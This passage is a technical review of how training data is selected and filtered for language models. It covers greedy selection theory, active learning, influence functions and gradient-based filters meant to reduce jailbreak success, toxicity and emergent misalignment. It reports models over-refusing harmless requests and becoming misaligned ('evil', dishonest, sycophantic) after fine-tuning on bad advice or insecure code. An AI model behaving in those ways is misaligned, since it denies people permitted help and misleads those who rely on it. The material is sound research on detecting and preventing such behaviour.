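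Safety data might contain such pairs. For example, the first parameter might control how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second how readily it refuses in general. Training on a refusal of a harmful request would improve the distinction a little and make the model much readier to refuse. Training on a helpful answer to a harmless request in nearly the same words would also improve the distinction a little, but make the model much less ready to refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues build their safety data from look-alike requests of this kind. The gradients in this example are invented, and real ones may not cancel so neatly.

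At a learning rate of 0.1, the same two examples score 0.029 each and 0.095 together. A greedy selector could now pick one of them first, but their individual scores still add up to only 0.058, well below the pair's score.

The approximate rule in GREATS, by contrast, ignores an example's own penalty, so it initially scores each of the two at 0.5, even at a learning rate of 1. After selecting one, it scores the other at 4.25. It can therefore find the pair, but it would just as readily select the first example from a batch without a partner for it, and that step would raise the target loss by 1.625.

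### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

The standard guarantee for greedy selection requires submodularity, the formal name for diminishing returns. A set score $F$ is submodular if an example always adds at least as much to a small set $A$ as to any larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A\cup\{i\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B\cup\{i\}) - F(B).$$

For the batch score, whether returns diminish depends on pairs of examples. Having example $j$ in the set changes how much example $i$ adds to the score by exactly $-\eta^2 g_i^{\top} H g_j$. Returns diminish if $g_i^{\top} H g_j$ is never negative, as with the two copies. For the complementary examples, this product is −3.75, so each makes the other more valuable.

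George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size. Krause and Guestrin (2012) explain in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that this guarantee requires the score to be submodular, to be zero for the empty set, and never to fall as the set grows. Every item must also count equally toward the size limit.

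To prove this, let $F^*$ be the score of the best set of $k$ items, and let $A$ be the set the greedy selector has chosen so far. Adding the best set to $A$ would give a score of at least $F^*$, because adding items never lowers the score. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from adding each of the best set's $k$ items to $A$ must sum to at least $F^* - F(A)$, so one of them adds at least $1/k$ of that gap. The greedy choice adds at least as much. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is less than $1/e$.

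The batch score breaks two of these conditions. Adding the second copy lowers the score from 0.495 to 0.18, and an example adds more when a complementary one is already in the batch. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GREATS therefore lacks the guarantee, though its developers had conjectured that a weaker form of submodularity might hold.

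That weaker form requires the separate gains from a group of items to sum to at least $\gamma$ times the gain from adding the group together, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If adding items also never lowers the score, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best score. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their score meets both conditions, with $\gamma$ above zero. It gives each example a non-negative weight instead of just including or excluding it, so a larger set can never be worse, because the selector can set a weight to zero. Their full method also limits how many examples come from each subject area. For that method they prove a different bound, which holds on average and weakens as the gradients become more alike.

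Weights also help with complementary examples, but not by much in theory. If the selector above can train on $(0.5, 2)$ at a weight of about 0.12, training on it alone gains 0.029. Two such gains add up to only 12% of the 0.5 gained by the pair, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.12 and the $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ bound guarantees at most 11% of the best score.

Greedy selection often does far better than its guarantee. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted score of the same family, with the other examples in the batch as the target. On batches small enough to search completely, its greedy selector averaged 99.99% of the best possible score and never fell below 99.6%. But a near-optimal score need not make a much better model. In the paper's fine-tuning tests, GREATS improved average accuracy by only 0.4 points over training on every candidate in the batch,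 while the paper's own method improved it by 2.3 to 2.4 points.

### Batches in active learning

Active learning faces the same problem. There, a developer chooses unlabelled examples and pays people to label them, usually in batches. A popular score called BALD measures how much an example's label would reveal about the model's parameters $\omega$:

$$I(y;\omega \mid x) = \mathbb{H}(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,\mathbb{H}(y \mid x, \omega).$$

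$\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high when the model as a whole is unsure of the label but each plausible setting of its parameters gives a confident answer, which means the settings disagree.

Suppose four parameter settings are equally likely, and two of them predict one label for an example while the other two predict a different label. Learning the label gives one bit of information about which setting is correct. An exact copy of the example also gives one bit by itself, but the two labels together still give only one. Replacing the copy with an example that splits each pair of settings would bring the total to two bits. Adding up BALD scores gives two bits in both cases. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) corrects this double counting by scoring the labels jointly, as $I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\omega \mid x_1,\dots,x_b)$, and builds the batch greedily.

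One test used handwritten digits, with three slightly noisy versions of each training image. Choosing ten images at a time by BALD worked worse than choosing at random, but BatchBALD still performed well. On the original dataset, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while BALD needed 250.

BatchBALD's joint score is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to it. This relies on the labels being independent of each other once the parameters are known. Krause and Guestrin prove the general result for choosing sensors to monitor hidden quantities, such as room temperatures, and show why independence matters. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the goal is to learn whether they match. Seeing one coin gives no information about this, so a greedy selector would have no basis for choosing either, even though seeing both gives the answer.

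The independence condition fits BatchBALD because the method selects examples for their information about all the parameters. It may not hold for a developer who cares about one target behaviour, since two labels can still be dependent once the answer on the target example is known. So the 63% guarantee for learning about the whole model doesn't necessarily apply when selecting examples for a target set.

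Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) found in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BatchBALD can still pick the same point twice. In a small problem with two classes, its best batch of two requested both labels at the same point. They blame a confusion between uncertainty that more data would remove and noise in the labels. This is a fair practical complaint, although the choice isn't irrational. A second label at the same point adds information if every label is an independent noisy reading, but it wastes money if the annotator would just repeat the first answer.

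Their alternative measures joint uncertainty about the predicted probabilities instead of the labels, using the logarithm of the determinant of a covariance matrix. This score falls to minus infinity if two points are identical. It was also faster to compute, since the computation for exact BatchBALD grows exponentially with batch size, so large batches require sampling. On a set of small photographs, the new score gave better accuracy for batches of 10 and 50, and slightly better accuracy even when points were chosen one at a time.

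Other methods spread the batch out directly. Core-set selection, which Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese introduced for neural networks in 2018, is designed to leave no example in the pool far from a chosen one. Its greedy version repeatedly takes the example farthest from everything chosen so far. The largest distance from any example to its nearest chosen one is then at most twice the smallest possible. BADGE, from 2019, computes each example's last-layer gradient as if the model's prediction were the correct label, then samples examples whose gradients lie far from those already chosen. Uncertain examples have large gradients, so the batch tends to be both uncertain and varied. In *BatchGFN* (2023), Malik, Lahlou and colleagues list BADGE's heavy computation as a drawback.

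Selecting examples that are far apart helps when examples complement each other. The gradients $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, -2)$ are far apart, so a method that spreads its choices is likely to pick both, but it is just as likely to pick outliers that don't help with the target.

### When the model changes between choices

The 63% guarantee for sets assumes that the selector chooses everything in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends it to choices made one at a time, where the selector sees the result of each choice before making the next. For example, someone placing sensors that may fail can see whether each one works before deciding where to put the next. The extended guarantee requires that an item's expected gain, given everything observed so far, never rises as observations accumulate. If this holds and adding items never lowers the expected value, the greedy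 policy achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the expected value of the best policy, even one that plans ahead.

Their theory covers a common form of active learning, in which each label rules out some hypotheses and the aim is to narrow them down quickly. Without the condition, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best result for every problem. This is true even if a set's value is just the sum of its items' values. An item with no value of its own can reveal which others are valuable, but a greedy policy doesn't count that information when choosing items.

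Training a neural network falls outside this framework for a different reason. Each training step changes the model, and with it the gradients and value of every remaining example, whereas placing a sensor only reveals whether it already works. Even if the batch score were submodular at every step, the guarantee would apply only to each step's batch, measured by that step's score, and not to the finished model. Kirsch and colleagues extend the 63% guarantee to the whole active learning loop, but only under idealised conditions.

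Malik and colleagues train a network to propose good batches, but the right proposals change each time the main model learns from new labels. To prepare the network for this change, they use the current model to generate labels for the next batch, retrain the model on them, and train the proposing network on the resulting scores. The proposing network then needed less training to adapt when the real labels arrived. They showed this only on a toy regression problem. The method is meant to save computation, and it still picks each batch for its immediate value.

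### Influence does not add up

Influence functions have the same weakness as other single-example scores. People usually estimate the effect of removing a set by summing the influences of its members. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study how to find the $k$ training examples whose removal would change a chosen prediction most. They prove that using these sums can pick the wrong set even in linear regression.

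Part of the trouble is that the influence function underestimates the effect of removing unusual examples. But even exact leave-one-out effects do not add up. Suppose the data contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$, meaning how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the point's own label. Removing all the copies changes the prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. With three copies and $h = 0.3$, that is 21 times, where adding up would give three. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It is the problem with duplicates that Garima and colleagues pointed out, since the copies that remain hold the fit in place. The opposite, cancellation, occurs when removing either of two examples would raise the prediction but removing both raises it less than removing one.

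Rescoring after each removal helps with cancellation. Hu and colleagues prove that this adaptive method finds the best pair in their setting, provided the pair includes the most influential single example. In tests on concrete strength, simulated waveforms and handwritten digits, the sets it found were more influential than those found by one-pass scoring at every size they tried. Rescoring cannot fix amplification, because the first removal may already be wrong. They also show that a second-order estimate of a set's effect is generally not submodular, and infer that the true effect probably isn't either, in which case the greedy guarantee would not apply.

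*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points and a fitted line. Removing one particular point changes the slope more than removing any other single point, so a greedy method removes it first. But the best three points to remove are the three leftmost. Removing all three flattens the line completely, even though removing any one of them alone changes the slope less than removing the greedy method's first choice.

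For a single regression coefficient, they can find the best set exactly. Removing a set $S$ changes the coefficient by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{C - \sum_{i\in S} c_i},$$

where $w_i$ measures how hard point $i$ pulls on the slope, $c_i$ measures how firmly it pins the slope down, and $C$ is the total of all the $c_i$. The top and bottom each add up, but their ratio does not. The algorithm guesses the largest possible change, $r$, and scores each point by $w_i + r c_i$. It takes the top $k$, computes the change that removing them would really cause, and uses that as the next guess until the set stops changing. Checking every set of ten among 100 points would take about 200 days at a million sets a second.

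Individual scores are therefore enough in this special case, as long as they correctly account for the effect of the rest of the set. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network. These results concern the most extreme sets, and for typical sets the sum of the individual effects may be much closer to the effect of the whole set. But a selector that takes the top-ranked examples chooses an extreme set, often one full of similar examples.

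### Choosing safety data for coverage

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) chose safety data by how well it covered different kinds of preference. They started with 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets and kept 10,000 or 30,000 for training. Their method has no target set and needs no trial training run.

It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the better and the worse response. It then measures this difference along the main directions of variation in the largest dataset, and along further directions specific to each of the others. The resulting list of numbers has a length $q$, which serves as the pair's strength. Any two pairs also have a similarity $K$, which is 1 if their numbers are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. A set's score is the logarithm of a determinant, as in the method of Ober and colleagues.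 For two pairs the determinant is essentially

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - K_{12}^2),$$

so strong pairs raise it and near-duplicates push it towards zero. The selector adds pairs greedily, mostly by how much they increase this score, with a small extra weight on strength.

Robustness in the table is one minus the average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests. The version without diversity uses similar features but ranks pairs by strength alone.

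| Model | Pairs selected | Without diversity | With diversity | All 259,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10,000 | 0.908 | 0.956 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30,000 | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.977 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10,000 | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30,000 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.744 |

Diversity added about four to five points with 10,000 pairs. With 30,000 it added half a point or less, which could easily be noise. That makes sense if redundancy does more damage in a smaller set. Much of the improvement came from the strength scores, since 30,000 random pairs gave only 0.811 on the Llama model.

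A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. One rival method, which trains on the preference data before selecting from it, produced a larger Llama model that refused 39% of harmless requests in one test. Zhang and colleagues report that their own method did not have this problem. But their scores for general usefulness measure truthfulness and the handling of toxic language, not willingness to answer harmless requests.

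Squaring each measurement to build the features could make over-refusal harder to avoid. Squaring discards the sign, so two pairs that push the model in exactly opposite directions can look identical. A pair that favours refusing a harmful request and a pair that favours answering a similar but harmless one may differ in this way. The selector would then tend to keep one pair and drop the other as a duplicate.

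## Using one-step scores to find data that damages safety

The best evidence that one-step scores can improve safety comes from using them to remove training data. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson ranked harmless-looking instruction data by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the top 100 examples. As Reddy and colleagues recount, the model's attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests it complies with) rose above 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The top 100 contained nothing harmful, and many were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions.

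This suggests that a small part of an ordinary dataset can cause much of the damage to safety, and that filters can use gradients to find it. But training on 100 examples is a very short run, which suits a one-step score. The result doesn't show that removing such examples from a large dataset would protect a model trained on the rest.

### SafeTulu

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tried this on the whole of Tulu 3:

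1. Compute each example's gradient in a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, for the linear layers of its last four blocks. Compress each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix by random projection, then approximate the matrix as a product of two vectors, $uv^{\top}$, which takes only 64 numbers to store.
2. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public collection of responses labelled for safety, and group these answers into clusters.
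3. Score each example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
4. Remove the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tune on the rest.

The similarity between an example and an unsafe answer with vectors $u'$ and $v'$ is

$$\sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell),$$

summed over the layers $\ell$. This equals the inner product of the two approximated gradients, so here a high score is a bad sign.

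They compared the filtered dataset, SafeTulu, with three other ways of removing 20% of the data. The first removed examples at random. The second used Qwen3 8B to rate each example's safety from 0 to 5. The third was their own version of the 2024 gradient method, whose target is the average gradient of unsafe answers minus that of safe answers to the same requests. The table gives the success rate of GCG attacks in percent, averaged over three training runs. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

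| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Judge | 2024 gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The headline fall of up to 22% is the relative fall for the Qwen model, equal to 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also gave the lowest rate on all four models against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation, though those falls were only 3 to 7 points. The scores were computed only one step ahead on a different, smaller model, but they still predicted something useful about models trained for 2,297 steps.

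The models became safer without losing much capability. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, no model's score fell by more than a point compared with training on all the data. The Qwen model's scores rose by 2 to 9 points, but most of them also rose when examples were removed at random, so the filter probably caused little of the improvement. Refusals of harmless requests were common with every dataset. SafeTulu changed the refusal rate by less than four points in either direction, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing more.

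The comparison with the judge is less one-sided than the table suggests. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven different parts of Tulu 3, including mathematics, code and tables. Its ratings are whole numbers and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random, so it had probably rated most of this data as perfectly safe. If so, it flagged only about 5% of the dataset, and roughly three-quarters of what it removed was chosen at random. On Llama 3.2 1B, the two filters performed about equally when they removed 5% or 10% of the data. The gradient filter did better at 20%, and its best result (30.3) was still better than the judge's best (35.0, at 10%).

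Removing 40% of the data by gradient score brought the attack success rate back up to 39.0, no better than no filtering. Reddy and colleagues suggest that by then the filter was removing data that supports safety. Even at 20%, it removed 39% and 41% of two collections of safety training data, including plain refusals of harmful requests. A refusal and an unsafe answer can be about the same subject, and when the target is made only of unsafe answers, nothing in the score corrects for that similarity.

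### Separating harm from ordinary text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into a more severe version of this problem in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a small model (Pythia-160M) from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, then used influence functions to find the documents that contributed most to toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Standard influence functions missed much of the harmful data and flagged documents that the model needed to learn to write.

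Suppose one parameter controls general fluency and another controls toxicity. The gradient of a toxic sentence is mostly in the fluency parameter, say $(10, 1)$. An ordinary document with gradient $(3, 0)$ then scores 30, while a toxic document with gradient $(1, 2)$ scores only 12. If we subtract the gradient of a harmless sentence, $(10, 0)$, from the toxic sentence's gradient, the scores become 0 and 2.

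Coalson and colleagues make this subtraction with averages over many toxic and harmless completions. They also score each token separately, since a long document may contain only one toxic sentence, and prioritize documents where high-scoring tokens are dense. They keep the selected tokens (at most 2% of the data) in training but reverse the sign of their loss, so that the model learns to make them less likely. The table shows how often Pythia-410M produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts.

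| Training method | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.5% |
| Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% |
| Standard influence scores, reversed loss | 43.4% |
| Improved scores, selected tokens left out of the loss | 26.3% |
| Improved scores, reversed loss | 8.5% |

Both the better scores and the reversed loss matter. The same classifier helped choose the targets and measure the results, which may exaggerate the method's benefit. With a different classifier, Pythia-1B's measured toxicity rate still fell from 56% to 23%. The models also became somewhat less fluent, especially the larger ones.

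Subtracting a safe gradient is not enough to make a good filter, since the 2024 gradient method also does this and did worse than SafeTulu. One possible reason is that it compares each example with a single average, whereas SafeTulu uses the nearest of several clusters and can match more specific kinds of harm. Reddy and colleagues did not test the subtraction and the clustering separately.

### Filtering data that causes emergent misalignment

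Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training data and the resulting harm concern different subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. When the model was then asked 44 questions on other subjects, such as medical emergencies and what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

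To build the target, they sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and had another model rate them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question, which cancels much of what good and bad answers have in common. They then scored the training examples in two ways, by cosine similarity to this target and by an influence function with approximate curvature.

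Removing a random 20% of the data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs. Leaving out the curvature made the results only slightly worse here.

WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, was less useful for filtering, since removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. In another test, on data that was half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, much better than the influence scores did. Filtering by influence still reduced misalignment slightly more, so bad examples evidently differ in how much damage they do. The most influential ones tended to be absurd, such as telling a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA. The least influential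 included recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

The model is still badly misaligned after a five-point reduction. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it, so removing a fifth of the advice could not have solved the problem.

Different models' scores also rank the examples differently. Scores from two runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data, other models' scores usually had a smaller effect than OLMo's own. This is less of a problem when the data is more closely related to the harm. SafeTulu's scores came from a small Qwen model and also helped Llama and OLMo models. In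 the toxicity experiments, only about 45% of the tokens selected by different scoring models overlapped, but the trained models were about equally non-toxic.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of a trait, such as "evil", as the target instead of the loss on particular answers. A direction $v$ in the model's internal activations represents the trait. If $a(x)$ is the activation on a text $x$, the trait's strength is $v \cdot a(x)$, and the gradient of this strength replaces the target gradient in the influence function. This should make the score depend less on shared wording.

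They also derive two approximations that require no gradients. Projection Difference measures how much further the training response lies along $v$ than the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector Filter uses only the training response. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter.

On four datasets, each half bad data, Concept Influence was the most effective way to raise or lower how "evil" Qwen2.5-7B became. The approximations often matched ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice, but were less reliable otherwise. Vector Filter, for example, sometimes failed completely on mathematics with mistakes. The ranking of the methods also depended on the trait, and for sycophancy, Projection Difference was best on two of the four datasets.

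Vector Filter did best on ordinary conversation data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest raised the score to 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, since the harm grew with the amount of data.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared most of these methods on honesty. They mixed correct data with 1% to 50% harmful data (wrong mathematics, wrong medical answers or insecure code), fine-tuned on the mixture, and found test questions that the model now answered worse than before. Each such question $q$ gives a pair, the new bad answer and the old good one. PRISM's target direction is the average over these questions of

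$$\pi_q\,(g_{q,\text{bad}} - g_{q,\text{good}}),$$

where $\pi_q$ is the probability of the bad answer divided by the combined probability of both, adjusted for length. Questions where the model strongly prefers the bad answer therefore count for more. After scoring, they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained.

The table shows their results averaged over all 20 combinations of model, data type and harmful share. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful example ranks above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

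| Method | AUC | Dishonesty rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | – | 57.2% |
| Random removal | 0.50 | 56.9% |
| LESS | 0.31 | 57.2% |
| Concept Influence | 0.48 | 56.9% |
| Vector Filter | 0.52 | 55.5% |
| IF-Guide | 0.53 | 55.2% |
| PRISM | 0.66 | 53.1% |

PRISM had the lowest or joint-lowest rate in 16 of the 20 settings. Each result comes from a single run, and judging by the rates, the test had 274 questions, so each rate has a sampling error of about three points. The average difference of four points between PRISM and random removal is more convincing, but the target pairs came from the same benchmark as the test. When 1% of the data was harmful, there was also no damage to repair, because the models trained on unfiltered data were already less dishonest than before fine-tuning.

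The other methods did badly, although some of them had worked well elsewhere. LESS ranked harmful examples below correct ones in every setting, so filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of good data. Lin and colleagues do not explain this result, but it shows that a method can be good at choosing useful data and still be worse than random at finding harmful data.

### Which checkpoint to score from

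Most of these experiments on emergent misalignment used a model that had already become misaligned, which a developer still deciding what to train on does not yet have. Paulo and colleagues computed their scores at the final, misaligned checkpoint. Kowal and colleagues took the test answers for their gradient methods from the fine-tuned model, and PRISM's pairs require a completed harmful run.

To test whether the signal exists beforehand, Reddy and colleagues repeated their comparison of insecure and secure programs using gradients from the original models. The table gives the AUC for ranking insecure programs above secure ones.

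| Model | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's ranking was only slightly better than chance. The Mistral model's ranking was worse than chance, so a filter based on it would have removed more secure code than insecure code. The gradients were compressed the same way before and after fine-tuning, so a poor estimate is unlikely to explain the change in Mistral. More likely, the connection between insecure code and harmful answers forms during training, and a score computed at the start misses it because it covers only one step of training. But the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones, which may explain some of the separation.

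A further test complicates the earlier explanation that compression lost most of the signal in Qwen. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients with harmful answers from Mistral, the AUC was 0.247. A result so far below chance means that Qwen's compressed gradients do separate the two kinds of code, but rank them in the wrong order for that target. With Mistral's gradients and Qwen's answers, the AUC was still 0.832.

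SafeTulu's scores came from a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3, and they still improved safety, so the scoring did not need a damaged model. Reddy and colleagues think this is because instruction data is linked more directly to weaker refusals than insecure code is to general harm. The results for Vector Filter and Projection Difference fit this explanation, since both run on the original model and work best when the data resembles the test.

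If the link forms only during training, a developer can train on everything once, test the model for harm, use the damaged checkpoint to score and filter the data, and retrain on what remains. This takes roughly twice the training computation and works only if the tests detect the harm.

### Why a rough ranking can be enough

A filter that removes a fifth of a large dataset does not need accurate predictions for individual examples, which one-step scores often fail to give. Suppose the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the examples' true effects, and both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring fifth then has an average true effect about $1.4\rho$ standard deviations above the mean, or 0.42 standard deviations if $\rho = 0.3$. Many examples will be misranked, but the errors largely average out over the nearly 188,000 that SafeTulu removed.

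This calculation assumes that the effects roughly add up and that many examples push the model in the same harmful direction. If 50 examples caused most of the harm, a filter with $\rho = 0.3$ could easily leave enough of them in the data to do damage.

Redundancy also causes less trouble when removing data than when selecting it. A filter gives near-copies of a harmful example similar scores, so it tends to remove them together, which is what the developer wants.

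In all these experiments, the researchers chose which harm the score should detect. The target did not have to cover every case of that harm. Paulo and colleagues got about the same results with half of their test questions as with all of them, and scores based on one category of question also predicted misalignment in the others. But all the categories belonged to the same broad misalignment. Reddy and colleagues used only SafeRLHF's unsafe answers as targets and did not test for sycophancy, so nobody knows whether their filter would also remove data that teaches a model to flatter its users.

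## Behaviours that cannot be traced to a few examples

Filtering by per-example scores can work only if some examples contribute much more to a behaviour than others. This doesn't seem to be true of many habits that models show after fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from Rosser and Lee's *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026). They tried to remove seven behaviours from the open model OLMo 3 7B by filtering its fine-tuning data, and clearly succeeded with only one, refusal.

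### Seven behaviours of OLMo 3

The seven behaviours were:

- using bold text and other heavy formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee started from the version of OLMo 3 7B that precedes supervised fine-tuning. It had already gone through mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, instruction following and worked reasoning. To make repeated retraining practical, they used about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the real fine-tuning data, and trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 64, whose update to each weight matrix can have at most 64 independent directions.

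They scored every document for each behaviour with four kinds of method:

- A probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. They trained it to separate synthetic answers that strongly show the behaviour from answers that show the opposite.
- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each document and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour.
- An activation method, which checks whether fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a document in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
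- EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate inverse curvature matrix.

They then removed the top 10% or 25% of documents, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of documents at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to 100 test questions per behaviour.

Apart from refusal, removing the top 10% generally did no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% helped little more. Only about 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". A 10% filter can remove fifty times that many documents, yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Filtering with the probe did appear to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that run had mostly failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on the other behaviours also looked like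 those of the starting model. For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also used the judge's ratings to remove increasing amounts of data in steps. The behaviour declined, but never faster than with random removal.

Refusal was different. Filtering with the probe or the judge reduced it, and training on coding problems alone did not produce it. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked quarter of documents for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%. So an identifiable minority of the documents does cause refusal, which is unfortunately the behaviour on the list that developers most want to keep.

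These were small runs on one model family, with a short, hand-picked list of behaviours. Only 49% of the adapter's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the published model. With 100 questions per behaviour, a modest advantage over random removal could also go unnoticed.

### A control with known bad data

The scoring methods could have been poor, so Rosser and Lee tested them on data where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

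| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Perfect labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The control supports the judge and the probe but gives little support to EK-FAC, whose lead over random removal is about the size of the sampling error for 800 answers. EK-FAC also removed slightly more of the bad data than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. The difference may be noise between runs, or EK-FAC may have removed the less damaging examples, since Paulo and colleagues found that bad examples differ in how much harm they do.

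Several differences explain why success here did not carry over. The control removed half of the data instead of 10% or 25%. More importantly, all the harm came from one source, and the remaining conversations did not cause it. Risky financial advice is also easy for a judge to recognise among ordinary chats, whereas nobody knew what the documents responsible for OLMo's behaviours would look like. The judge was instructed to give most ordinary coding answers a score of zero, but training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours.

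### Diffuse or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The behaviours may be diffuse, meaning that fine-tuning teaches them but each document contributes only a little. Or they may be elicited, meaning that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, and fine-tuning only makes it adopt that character more consistently. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the general version of this second explanation, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

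Rosser and Lee retrained the adapter on only the coding problems, and separately on only the reasoning and science problems. Every behaviour except refusal appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Solutions to programming exercises seem unlikely to teach a model to lean liberal, so the coding-only experiment favours elicitation, but it can't rule out that the solutions contain faint traces of the behaviour.

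Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier hint of this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B only on school mathematics problems and compared its answers to general requests with those of a model trained on varied instructions. The mathematics model won 23.7% of the comparisons, while the model before this training won 2.4%. Training only on poems worked about as well as mathematics. Training on chess games had no effect, so evidently not every narrow dataset brings out general instruction following.

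Rosser and Lee also tested whether the model showed these behaviours before fine-tuning. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its results were closer to the fine-tuned model's on every behaviour, and for some the gap disappeared. Gaps remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after coding-only training. The model probably acquired much of its character in mid-training, since the mid-training data included Tulu 3, an earlier source of the fine-tuning data.

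If so, filtering should work better on a model that has skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee tried this with two behaviours, and filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but still less effective than they had expected.

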